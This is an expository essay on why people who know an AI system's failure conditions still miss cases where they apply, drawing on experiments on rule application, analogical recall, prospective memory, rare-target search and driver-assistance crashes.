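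For a true borderline case, there may be no fact about whether it belongs to the region, so q may not be the probability of anything. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding the weak spots of image models, avoids this problem by scoring how strongly each case fits a description, from 0 to 1, then checking whether errors become more common as the score rises. If the error rate climbed steadily from 2% at a score of 0 to 60% at a score of 1, it would pass 20% at a score of 0.31. The user would then only have to decide whether a question is complex enough to be risky, not whether it really counts as complex. She would still have to place the question on the scale, and the cases near the threshold would be middling ones, where McCloskey and Glucksberg found that people contradict even themselves.

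## Why is a clear rule misapplied to a case in plain view?

Users sometimes misjudge whether a case fits a failure description even when the description is exact, they have it in mind, and every feature it mentions is on the screen.

### Kant's regress

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that knowing a rule and applying it take different abilities. He called the second the power of judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* quotes his definition of it as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule". His argument that no further rule can replace this ability is a regress:

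1. To apply a rule, a person has to judge whether the case falls under it.
2. Suppose a second rule explains how to make that judgement.
3. The person now has to judge whether the case falls under the second rule.
4. A third rule would leave the same task, and so would every rule after it.

To apply a rule, a person must at some point recognise that the case fits, without relying on another rule. A user who knows that an AI does badly on hotel reviews with more than three exclamation marks still has to recognise an exclamation mark. Someone could tell her that it is a vertical stroke above a dot, but then she would have to recognise strokes and dots.

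Kant concluded that a physician, a judge or a statesman can know many excellent rules, well enough to teach them, and still stumble in applying them. He gave two possible reasons. The physician may lack natural judgement, and so understand a rule in general but be unable to tell whether a particular patient falls under it. Or he may have had too little practice with examples and real cases. Kant thought examples sharpen judgement but often weaken people's grasp of the rule itself, because few examples fit it exactly.

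Because of the regress, the user must still recognise each case herself, however detailed the failure description is. Adding detail also has a practical limit. The psychologists Brooks and Hannah (2006) note that a rule expanded far enough would become a "tome" of no use for efficient communication or for teaching medicine.

But the regress can end at something nearly everyone does without effort, such as spotting an exclamation mark, so it doesn't establish that people often go wrong. Experiments are needed to find out how often people fail at this last step and what misleads them.

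### Builders and Diggers

In 1991 Scott Allen and Lee Brooks published experiments with a rule that was easy to apply and had no exceptions. Participants sorted drawings of imaginary animals into "Builders" and "Diggers". *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006) gives one version of the rule: an animal is a Builder if it has at least two of six legs, an angular body and spots, and otherwise it is a Digger.

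Participants practised on eight animals and then classified eight new ones, each identical to a practised animal except for its spots. The change in spots moved half of the new animals into the opposite category and left the rest in the same one.

| Animal | Legs | Body | Spots | Builder features | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Two | Round | Yes | 1 | Digger |
| Same-category twin | Two | Round | No | 0 | Digger |
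| Practised | Six | Round | No | 1 | Digger |
| Opposite-category twin | Six | Round | Yes | 2 | Builder |

Participants were slower or less accurate on animals that looked like one they had practised on but belonged to the opposite category. For example, a Builder was harder to recognise if it looked like a familiar Digger. The rule gives the right answer for every animal, so the resemblance should not have mattered.

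*Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, Allen's (1990) doctoral thesis on this research, reports that participants had not abandoned the rule. They got some of the opposite-category twins right and usually noticed their mistakes at once. The effect remained when they concentrated on accuracy and took much longer over each answer, and fewer than half of them then considered resemblance to earlier animals as a cause of their errors. The effect disappeared when the animals appeared as written lists of features instead of pictures.

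Participants noticed their mistakes quickly, which suggests that they still used the rule to check their answers, but sometimes only after pressing the key. In work with an AI, checking late would matter less if the user could undo the decision.

### Was it really resemblance?

Thibaut and Gelaes pointed out that the opposite-category twins were also harder for someone who applied the rule and remembered nothing.

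One reason is that the spots came last in the rule. If a change of spots moves an animal to the other category, its legs and body must indicate different categories, so a person who checks the features in order always has to check the spots too. For a same-category twin, the legs and body agree, and the person can stop there. The other reason is that some same-category twins, but no opposite-category twins, had all three Builder features or none, so any two features gave the right answer.

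The researchers repeated a later version of the experiment with 24 students. They changed the order of the features in the rule and compared only animals that required three checks. The rule stayed in view on a sheet of paper. Students misclassified 6% of the same-category twins and 10% of the opposite-category twins, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers included the easier animals, the figures were 3% and 16%, and the difference was significant.

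This failure to replicate is weaker evidence than it looks. The controlled comparison included only two twins of each kind per student, so a gap of 20 percentage points would probably have shown up, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. The students also saw the new animals on their own, after four practised ones, whereas the earlier researchers had mixed all the practised animals in with the new ones. Allen had found that opposite-category twins caused more trouble when most of the surrounding animals were familiar.

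In a second experiment, with 20 students, the twins differed from the practised animals in body shape instead of spots, which made them look more like the practised animals. When ten other students saw each set of drawings for 300 milliseconds, they picked the twin with the changed body as the closer match 76% of the time.

| Feature that differed between twins | Errors on same-category twins | Errors on opposite-category twins |
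|---|---|---|
| Spots | 6% | 10% |
| Body shape | 3% | 45% |

The 45% error rate on these twins again comes from only two animals per student, but the rate across all the new animals was almost the same (43%). The students could use the rule, since they had misclassified the twins' originals only 10% of the time during practice, and they had it on paper in front of them when they made these errors.

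The results fit people who went by resemblance on roughly two answers in five and applied the rule on the rest. They also fit a group in which some people relied mostly on resemblance and others mostly on the rule. They don't fit guessing, which would also have produced about 50% errors on the same-category twins, or resemblance alone, which would have made people wrong on every opposite-category twin.

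It is less clear how resemblance misled them. A student may have made an error of judgement, remembering that "this one" was a Digger and skipping the rule. Or she may have made an error of perception, applying the rule correctly but seeing the animal's angular body as round because everything else matched a round-bodied animal. Both would produce errors on the opposite-category twins and none on the others, where body shape did not affect the category.

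Thibaut and Gelaes also found the effect when they cut the animals into parts and scattered the parts around the screen. Brooks and his colleagues had thought that people needed to see a distinctive whole. The newer result suggests that a close visual match between individual features can be enough. It may also explain why written lists did not produce the effect, since lists in the same typeface look much alike.

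### A rule that does not depend on resemblance

Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002), in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*, raised a different objection, that the rule "at least two of these three features" is equivalent to picturing an ideal Builder with all three and accepting any animal that comes close enough. People given such a rule are already judging resemblance, so it is not surprising if they also notice irrelevant resemblances.

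They therefore used rules in which every feature was necessary. They asked 91 students to decide whether abstract shapes were "good objects". For some students, a good object needed only an upside-down triangle at the side. For the others, it also needed a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. Everyone studied 12 examples of good objects, three times each, and then judged 96 new shapes. Some good objects differed from an example in one irrelevant feature and others in three.

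| Rule | Errors on all shapes | Good objects similar to an example: errors | Good objects less similar to the examples: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 2.8% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Three features | 7.6% | 4.6% | 6.1% |

Only the difference for the three-feature rule was statistically significant. Students using that rule were also slower on the less similar good objects, by 110 milliseconds in the first quarter of the test and 37 milliseconds in the last.

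If the rule is a failure description and the 12 shapes are the examples from onboarding, wrongly rejecting a good object amounts to missing a failure. People missed slightly more failures that looked unlike the examples. Resemblance did not make the opposite error more common: people wrongly accepted 9.1% of the rule-breaking shapes that were more similar to the examples and 10.6% of those that were less similar. Resemblance therefore still has an effect when the rule gives people no reason to consider it, but its effect on errors is far smaller than with the animals.

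### Why feedback does not remove the effect

In *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010) concluded from four experiments that people cannot consciously control how resemblance to earlier examples affects the way they apply a rule. People may therefore keep attending to resemblance even after finding that it doesn't help, when it would be sensible to stop.

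*Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017) compares two of these experiments. In the first, which appears to be the three-feature experiment from 2002, students received no feedback and recognised good objects 62 milliseconds faster on average if the objects resembled the examples. In the second, another group learned after every answer whether it was right. These students made fewer errors, but the advantage for similar objects was larger, at 114 milliseconds, and was still present in the last part of the test.

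This is a problem for theories in which people choose between applying the rule and comparing the case with remembered examples, depending on which works better. Brumby and Hahn simulated such a learner. Without feedback, it could match people's overall number of errors and, roughly, their 62-millisecond advantage for similar objects by comparing examples on 10% of the shapes. But it made its errors on different kinds of shapes than people did. With feedback, it learned to avoid comparisons because they had led to errors. At the setting that best matched people's errors, its advantage for similar objects was only 34 milliseconds, less than a third of the advantage people showed with feedback.

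People probably have some control over whether resemblance influences their judgment. Allen found that participants could set resemblance aside when it pointed to the wrong category for nearly every animal. In the experiments with abstract shapes, resemblance was uninformative but not consistently misleading, so people may have had less reason to resist it. Users of an AI that is usually right have even less reason to resist resemblance, because most new cases that resemble the AI's past successes will also be successes.

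Practice may not help either. Allen suggested that people can rely more on resemblance to earlier cases as they gain experience. Kovacs and Ashby (2022) studied how rule-guided behaviour becomes automatic and found signs that practice connected a group of similar-looking images directly to a hand movement, rather than making the abstract rule automatic. A user who has pressed "accept" for hundreds of similar cases might therefore press it for the next one before applying any rule, although neither study involved an AI.

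### Signs that doctors look at without noticing

Doctors can miss clearly visible features even when they know what those features mean. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman (2000) showed medical students and experts head-and-shoulder photographs of patients. Each photograph showed a key sign of the patient's condition. Three quarters came from textbooks, whose authors presumably chose them because the sign was clear.

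Experts and students both often overlooked signs that were visible in the photographs. When the researchers described only those signs in words, diagnostic accuracy rose by about 20% in both groups. Lack of medical knowledge can't explain this part of their errors, because the descriptions would not have helped participants who didn't know what the signs meant.

However, the description both told participants that the sign was present and singled it out from everything else in the picture. Some may have seen a patient's puffy face but not considered it important. The gain therefore covers both cases where participants didn't see the sign and cases where they saw it but didn't pick it out as relevant.

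Expectations also affected what people noticed. Participants reported more of the signs when the researchers suggested the correct diagnosis. A wrong expectation could plausibly make people miss features, as may have happened to the students who misclassified round and angular animals.

Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman note in *Using Comprehensive Feature Lists to Bias Medical Diagnosis* that clinicians routinely report only some of the features in a case, though they can see the others once someone points them out.

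A doctor who knows that an AI is unreliable on patients with a particular visible sign could fail in the same way. She would remember the warning, look at the patient, and wrongly conclude that it didn't apply. Studying the warning again would not help, because she misjudged the patient.

### A credit note that looks like an invoice

The same mechanism could lead someone to miss an AI's failure. Suppose an office uses an AI to enter suppliers' documents into its accounts. The AI handles invoices well but treats credit notes, which reduce the amount owed to a supplier, as further bills to pay. In onboarding, a clerk learned an exact description of the failure: "The AI is wrong on every document headed 'Credit note'." She saw one example, from another supplier.

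She has since approved many invoices from a supplier with a green logo and an unusual layout, and the AI entered all of them correctly. Today the supplier sends a credit note with the same logo, layout, colours and currency, and only the heading is different. She glances at the page, takes it for another invoice, and approves the entry. She may have relied on her memory of the earlier invoices instead of applying the rule, or she may have misread the heading as the familiar one.

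None of the experiments with animals, shapes or photographs involved an AI, so this explanation is an inference. To test it, researchers could teach clerks the rule and then give them credit notes from familiar and unfamiliar suppliers, all with the same heading in the same place. If resemblance causes the misses, the hit rate should be lower for familiar suppliers.

Mozannar and colleagues provide a way to make the inference more precise. Their model of how people generalise from training, in which similar examples vote on what to do, belongs to a family called *nearest-neighbour* models. They adopted it because psychologists had proposed that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences. Each recalled example votes for its own lesson, "rely on the AI" or "don't", with a weight equal to its similarity K to the new case. The share of the vote for relying on the AI is therefore

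Σ K(z, zᵢ) over recalled examples with the lesson "rely" ÷ Σ K(z, zᵢ) over all recalled examples

and the user relies on the AI if this is above one half.

Mozannar and colleagues applied the model to examples from onboarding, but here it also covers cases the clerk remembers from her work. Suppose she remembers six of the supplier's invoices and the one credit note from onboarding, and recalls an example only if its similarity to the current document is above 0.30. Similarity is the weighted share of matching features among heading, logo, layout, colours and currency. Today's credit note matches each invoice on everything but the heading, and matches the onboarding credit note only on heading and currency. The table shows what happens as she gives more weight to the heading and divides the rest equally among the other four features.

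| Weight on the heading | Similarity to each invoice | Similarity to the earlier credit note | Share of the vote for relying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 92% | Rely |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 83% | Rely |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0% | Don't rely |

With equal weights, the six invoices easily outweigh the earlier credit note. When the heading counts for half, the credit note is the closest single match, but the six invoices together still outweigh it. If she remembered only one invoice, she would make the right decision at this weight. In the model, a long run of successes can therefore cause a miss even though the user remembers the failure and finds it the most similar case. When the heading counts for 75%, the invoices fall below the threshold and only the credit note counts.

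The clerk knows from the start that only the heading matters. If she gave it all the weight when comparing examples, she would make the same decisions as she would by applying the rule. Brumby and Hahn make this point about such models in general. The experiments suggest that people who know a rule shift weight towards the features that matter but often leave some on features the rule tells them to ignore.

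The model's main weakness as an account of informed users is that it doesn't separately represent a rule they can state. Students classifying the animals got more than half of the closest look-alikes right, presumably by checking the rule, whereas a pure vote among similar examples would have got them all wrong. A better model would let the rule sometimes override the vote. It would also need to explain when that happens, which the experiments have not settled.

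If the inference is correct, the errors will mostly be misses. In the laboratory, half of the animals people practised on were Builders and half were Diggers, so resemblance could mislead them in both directions. Someone who works with a reliable AI remembers mostly successes, so resemblance will often make a failure case look safe, which lowers the hit rate, but will rarely cause a false alarm.

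The effect may also depend on the kind of material. Invoices, X-rays and street scenes have a distinctive appearance. Typed questions to a chatbot are closer to the written lists of features, for which Allen found no effect. People might still judge a question by its similarity to another in wording or subject, but the experiments on pictures are only indirect evidence that they do.

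## Why does a known failure condition not come to mind when it applies?

The clerk who mistakes a credit note for an invoice may have the failure description in mind and still misjudge the page. Other users know the description, but nothing about the case makes them think of it, so they never ask whether it applies.

Being asked when an AI fails reminds people of its failure conditions. During work, only the details of the case can remind them, and those may not be enough. Suppose a nurse knows that a chatbot is unreliable on anything that changed after its training ended. She asks it for the highest safe dose of a drug for a child, and neither her question nor the answer mentions dates or changes. She may take the dose from the answer without thinking of this weakness, even though she would see at once that the warning could apply if a colleague asked whether the guidance might be new.

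Psychologists have studied such lapses for decades, but with puzzles, errands and searches for hidden objects rather than AI errors, so applying their results to AI users is an inference.

### A story that people remembered but did not use

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) tested whether people would use a story they had just memorised to solve a matching problem. In the problem, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would have no effect. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but any large force would set off mines on the roads. He splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together.

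In one experiment, 27 students studied and recalled this story and two irrelevant ones, then tried to solve the tumour problem a few minutes later. Twelve got a hint that one of the stories might help, without being told which, and 11 of them found the solution. Of the 15 who got no hint, three found it. Two of those three had only part of the solution and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 made the connection unprompted.

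The two groups remembered the story about equally well, so a test of what the students knew would not have distinguished them. Those with the hint had recalled 32.1 of its 43 points on average, and those without it 33.5.

However, besides being reminded of what they had read, they also learned from the hint that some of it was relevant, which left only three stories to try. At work, almost anything a person knows could be relevant, and nobody can try it all.

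The gap was smaller when the general's story was the only one students read. In another experiment, 43% of 37 students found the solution before any hint, and 76% had found it by the end. Twenty of these students worked on the problem for up to ten minutes, then read and recalled the story, then returned to the problem. Two solved it before reading the story and seven more did so straight afterwards. Another six needed the hint because they had not noticed that the story contained a solution to the problem they had just been working on.

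### What makes a case a good reminder

An army and a ray have little in common on the surface, so Holyoak and Koh (1987) tried a closer match in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*. Their students had come across the tumour problem and its solution in a psychology textbook three to seven days earlier. In what seemed an unrelated experiment, they had to work out how to repair the filament of a sealed light bulb with a laser that would break the glass at full strength. With no hint, 81% thought of using several weak lasers, compared with 10% of students whose textbooks did not cover the tumour problem. Most of the 19% who did not think of it had never learned the tumour problem's solution. Of the 18 students who could solve the tumour problem, 17 also solved the light bulb problem.

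Holyoak and Koh propose that each feature a person attends to partly activates memories that share it, and that a memory becomes available once its total activation passes a threshold. A laser resembles an X-ray, so the light bulb story has a strong link to the tumour problem that the general's story lacks. People may not think of a rule at all unless the current case is similar enough to ones they remember, although that similarity can also mislead them once they have the rule in mind.

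On this account, the wording of a failure description affects how easily a case brings it to mind. Every case covered by "Documents headed 'Credit note'" contains two words of the description, while a question about a child's dose may share none with "Anything that changed after training ended". The second description covers far more of what can go wrong, but as with the general's story, the user has to look past the subject of the question to a fact about it.

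Comparing examples can help people see what problems have in common when their details differ. In 1983 Gick and Holyoak gave some students two stories with the same solution, such as the general's and one about a fire chief who had a ring of people all throw buckets of water on a fire at once. The students wrote down how the stories were alike. These students were more likely to solve the tumour problem, both before and after a hint, than students who had compared one such story with an unrelated one.

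In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) then separated the effect of comparing the stories from the effect of just reading both. They also varied how long people waited before getting the problem. During the wait, everyone spent about half an hour on material for a different experiment.

| When the problem came | Compared the two stories? | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
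|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Yes | 47% | 68% |
| Immediately | No | 16% | 74% |
| After 30 minutes | Yes | 11% | 71% |
| After 30 minutes | No | 10% | 58% |
| After a week | Yes | 7% | 47% |
| After a week | No | 6% | 38% |

In the immediate test, comparing the stories roughly tripled the share of students who solved the problem unprompted. It made no difference to how many had solved it by the end, after a hint, so it helped people think of the stories rather than use them. Half an hour of other work removed the benefit. About 10% of people solve the problem without reading any story, and none of the delayed groups did significantly better than that before the hint. Yet most of those tested after 30 minutes could still use the stories when told to. The groups had only 15 to 35 people each, but the fall from 47% to 11% is large.

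AI users are usually in the position of the delayed groups. They learn the failure conditions in a training session and meet the cases days later, while doing other work. Someone who did well on a test at the end of the session could easily fail to think of the conditions the following week. But in later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak obtained unprompted solutions even after a week by using three stories, asking detailed questions about what the stories had in common, and rewording the problem to stress the shared feature.

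Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe the same general pattern in *Reviving inert knowledge*, where people tend to be good at applying a known solution to a new problem but often fail to think of earlier cases in new contexts.

### Remembering to check

The students had no reason to expect the stories to matter, but a user who has learned where an AI fails may have made a resolution, such as "I'll look up the dose myself if the guidance could be new." Psychologists call remembering to carry out such an intention *prospective memory*. It is event-based if a cue signals when to act, such as seeing a colleague you meant to give a message to, and time-based if the clock does. In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment with and without a hint, found the same advantage for the hint, and argued that thinking of a useful story is very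 similar to remembering an intended action.

People are more likely to remember to do something when the cue for it is *focal*, meaning that their main task already leads them to notice it. Suppose someone is sorting words by meaning and has to press a key whenever a certain word appears. She already reads every word for its meaning, so she will probably notice the cue. If she has to press the key for any word containing a certain syllable, the cue is nonfocal, because sorting by meaning gives her no reason to look at syllables.

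People might watch for a cue continuously, or the cue might bring the intention to mind without any watching. Einstein, Thomas and colleagues, in *Multiple processes in prospective memory retrieval*, tested these possibilities by measuring how fast people did their main task. Watching takes effort, so it should slow people down even on items where the cue is absent. Anderson and McDaniel, in *Retrieval in prospective memory*, note that people often respond well to focal cues with no such slowing. Under the leading theory, focal cues can prompt memory spontaneously and nonfocal cues require watching. Under a rival theory, a single process is at work in both cases, and people delay their responses as long as they need to for the intention to come to mind. On either view, responding to a nonfocal cue takes extra time or effort on every case, including those where the AI is right.

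For an AI user, whether a cue is focal depends on the job. A doctor judging whether a patient has pneumonia will look at the patient's age, so "unreliable on patients aged 80 or over" has a focal cue. Now suppose that the hospital whose AI fails on every image from machine B starts printing the machine's name in the corner of the screen. The feature is no longer hidden, but the doctor doesn't need it for her diagnosis and has no other reason to read it. She would have to remember to look at the corner each time. (If-then plans, which tie an action to one specific cue, are a possible remedy.)

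Watching for a nonfocal cue can take a lot of time. If checking the corner of each image takes five seconds, checking 1,000 images takes 83 minutes. If 200 of them come from machine B, that is 25 seconds for each one found. If only ten do, it is more than eight minutes for each, and many people would stop looking.

### Why rare targets go unnoticed

Even people whose only job is to look for something miss it more often when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner varied how often the target appeared in a visual search. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this *low-prevalence effect* with letters, driving hazards, baggage scans and mammograms.

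People may miss even more when targets appear less than 1% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been harder to see, which could explain some of the gap. In the 2005 experiment, by contrast, the researchers changed the frequency deliberately.

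People seem to miss targets defined by a category more often than particular objects. *How did I miss that?*, a study modelled on how radiologists overlook unexpected findings, had 12 people search for both at once. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them and only 5% of the particular objects. The gap closed only when category targets were four times as common as the particular objects. Descriptions of AI failures nearly always name categories, so people may miss the cases they describe for the same reason.

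### Do searchers stop early or demand more evidence?

Researchers disagree about why rarity has this effect. In one influential theory, a searcher has two thresholds. The *quitting threshold* determines how long she looks before deciding that nothing is there, and the *identification threshold*, or criterion, determines how much evidence she needs before calling an item a target. If targets are rare, she may give up sooner, or look straight at a target and dismiss it.

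Eye-tracking supports the idea that people miss rare targets because they stop searching early. In a study with targets in 10% of displays, people had never looked at 76% of the targets they missed. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, found that people also missed rare targets more often when stopping early should not matter. Some of their 193 participants watched letters drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a target. They could not report that a target was absent or end a search. Rarity reduced detection about as much as it did with static displays. In a second experiment, people looked for a common target and a rare one in the same displays. Stopping early should have affected both equally, but people missed the rare one more often. Becker and colleagues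 suggest that rarity instead raises an *activation threshold*, which would make people less likely to inspect a possible target.

The other explanation is that people become less willing to answer "present" when targets are rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe it as a consistent finding that rarity mainly changes this criterion, not people's ability to tell targets from other items. Some misses may also be slips by people used to pressing the same key. Caruso and colleagues cite work in which forced delays reduced the shift in criterion, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists slower responses among the measures that failed to improve detection of rare targets.

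An AI user could miss a failure condition because she stops early and accepts the output before looking at the feature that matters. She could also see the feature but decide that it doesn't count because her criterion is too strict. Only the first error resembles a failure condition that never comes to mind.

Feedback can also make people miss rare targets. Searchers who are told the right answer after each display mostly learn that "absent" was right, and they become more reluctant to say "present". In some realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards, this reluctance appeared only with feedback. When people sort single items into categories without feedback, rarity can instead lead them to count more doubtful items as members. A user who often finds out that the AI was right may therefore become less watchful than one who never finds out. But people in the sorting experiments had to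 judge every item, while an AI user who has forgotten the failure condition doesn't judge whether it applies.

### A region that covers 1% of cases

Suppose a failure region contains ten of every 1,000 cases, and the AI is wrong on 60% of cases inside it and 5% of those outside. The region accounts for only six errors per 1,000 cases, so a user will rarely see an error that reminds her of it. She has a 30% chance of seeing none of these errors in 200 cases. She also has to worry about the roughly 50 errors per 1,000 cases that the AI makes elsewhere.

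The region's size also changes how suspicious she ought to be. In the assembly-line game, flagging a case inside this region gains 8 cents on average compared with accepting the AI's answer, and flagging a case outside it loses 3 cents. She should therefore flag a case only if its features are more typical of the region than of other cases by a factor of at least

(3 / 8) × (cases outside ÷ cases inside)

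This value is 3.4 if the region covers 10% of cases and 37 if it covers 1%. The table shows the best she can do, again under the simplest version of signal detection theory, if she tells the two kinds of case apart as well as a user with a 70% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate.

| Share of cases in the region | Best hit rate | Best false alarm rate | Gain over accepting everything | Gain with perfect recognition |
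|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 5.7% | $3.17 | $8.00 |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% | $0.05 | $0.80 |

When a failure condition applies to only 1% of cases, a user's best policy misses six in seven of them. If she kept her 70% hit rate and 10% false alarm rate, then in 1,000 cases she would flag seven where the condition applies and 99 where it doesn't, and end up $2.41 worse off than if she had accepted everything. A user who has stopped thinking about a rare failure condition may therefore be responding sensibly to how seldom it matters.

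That depends on the stakes. If accepting a wrong answer cost 50 cents instead of 16, the best hit rate for the 1% region would be about 53%. The calculation also assumes that she finds the cases hard to tell apart. When a glance at a heading would settle the matter, a strict criterion barely lowers her hit rate, and she will miss the case only if she doesn't look.

Learning more failure conditions doesn't make any one of them more common. A user who knows ten, each covering a separate 1% of cases, will meet one of the ten about once in ten cases, but any particular one only about once in a hundred. Stephen Mitroff, who ran the study of the game, said that players seemed highly sensitive to how often each item appeared. If AI users respond the same way, often meeting some of the conditions will not keep the others in mind.

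## How does this happen on the road and in legal work?

Evidence from driving and legal work is closer to everyday use than evidence from puzzles and searches for hidden objects. In both fields, the warnings are public. Carmakers print them in owner's manuals, and judges and bar associations have repeatedly told lawyers that chatbots invent citations. When someone misses a failure, an official record often describes what happened.

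### The conditions a car is built for

A driving system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its developers built it for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. It is nearly the reverse of a failure description, since it specifies where the system should work and leaves the driver to treat everything else as risky.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, describes Ford's BlueCruise in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). BlueCruise is a partial automation, or Level 2, system, which means that it steers and controls the car's speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. The car checks some of the conditions for hands-free driving, and the driver has to notice others.

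| Condition | Who has to notice it |
|---|---|
| The road is a mapped highway with entrance and exit ramps | The car |
| The speed is no more than 80 mph | The car |
| Both sides of the lane have visible markings | The car |
| A vehicle ahead has no tail lights at night | The driver |
| A vehicle ahead is stationary | The driver |

A driver doesn't need to remember that BlueCruise depends on lane markings, because it won't stay on without them. But a driver on an approved highway, traveling at an approved speed, can still come upon a stationary vehicle. So someone who knows the operational design domain perfectly and stays inside it can encounter a case where the system fails.

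Some failure conditions also have no clear threshold. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, mentions a federal investigation into crashes in which Tesla's system failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. A driver can see fog, but she has to judge when it is too thick for the system. If she expects the car to alert her, she may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the fog is still thin enough.

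### Trained drivers who hit an obstacle

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers who know about such a limit act on it. The 106 participants, all Volvo employees, drove on a test track for about 30 minutes in a car that steered and kept its distance from the car in front almost perfectly. The lead car then swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car, about three seconds before the test car would reach it. Drivers could also have glimpsed the obstacle on a bend, 14 seconds before reaching it.

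For the first 30 drivers, the test car braked by itself. For the other 76 it did not, and 21 of them (28%) crashed.

Sixteen of those 76 drivers had read a two-page manual that stressed their duty to supervise the car, and five of them crashed. The other 60 had half an hour of training, most of them between a day and two weeks beforehand. They learned that the system does not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer to avoid them. Sixteen of these 60 drivers (27%) crashed despite having a clear description of the failure.

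Inattention explains only some of these crashes. Victor and colleagues describe all 21 drivers as having their eyes on the obstacle, although six of the 16 trained drivers who crashed glanced away at least once in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who avoided it. But six of the 16 said they hadn't noticed the obstacle before the lead car swerved, even though they had been looking towards it when it first came into view. Reminders to hold the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 trained drivers who got them from the car crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't get them.

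Eleven of the 16 said they realised too late that they had to act. One recalled thinking at first that the car "might handle this". Another had trusted it partly because "it had braked towards the lead car all the time". That remark fits the explanation suggested earlier for why the clerk approved a credit note, that the new case looked like the AI's past successes. A stationary car looks much like the lead car, which the system had followed without trouble for half an hour.

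However, a garbage bag looks nothing like a car, and by the published counts eight of 30 trained drivers hit each kind of obstacle. So resemblance to the lead car is probably not the whole explanation. Half an hour of faultless driving may have led people to believe the system would cope with anything in the road.

It isn't clear how many crashes the training prevented, because no untrained group faced an obstacle that the car ignored. The 44 trained drivers who avoided the obstacle may have done so without remembering the lesson, since anyone who sees a bag in the road may steer around it. The test also felt artificial to some participants. Some of those who had read the manual and crashed said that hitting the target in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous.

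*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator experiment, also found a delay between seeing a hazard and responding to it. Drivers began to brake or steer significantly later with the automation on than when driving manually. The only difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard was an isolated one, which the researchers suspect was due to chance.

### Limits that fade from memory

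The trained drivers encountered the obstacle within about two weeks of learning about it, but car owners may go for months without encountering a limit described in the manual.

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, followed 51 people over six weeks. Everyone drove the same 56 km of simulated highway three times with the same system, which holds a set speed and slows down to follow a car ahead. Beforehand, one group received a correct account of the system's limits, another an idealised account that mentioned no limits, and the third an account that included problems that never occurred.

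Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, explains how the study measured whether drivers expected trouble. Drivers worked on a visual task throughout the drive, and they should have done less of it when they expected a critical situation. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task when they came to situations the system might not handle. This is good evidence that people can match a stated limit to a live case without being prompted. Drivers given the idealised account became wary only after the system had failed once.

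In the third group, problems that drivers never experienced tended to disappear from their mental models, and the drivers were already less wary of them on the second drive. But the drivers may not have simply forgotten these problems. The extra warnings were false, and someone who sees a system work where it was supposed to fail has good reason to stop expecting the failure.

The thesis's second study avoids this difficulty because the limits were real. Fifteen drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control read the relevant parts of the owner's manual, then drove the same route on real roads ten times in two months. Here too, limits they never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. Ten trouble-free trips provide little evidence about a situation that doesn't occur on that route, so these drivers had no good reason to discard the warning. Drivers are also least likely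 to encounter, and so be reminded of, the rarest failure conditions, which are already hard to keep in mind.

The road study measured mental models with a questionnaire, so it provides evidence that people's belief in the limits weakened, but not that they missed a hazard as a result.

### Two crashes into stopped cars

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia. Three people died. As on Volvo's test track, a car ahead had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier. The cars recorded no braking or steering by either driver before impact.

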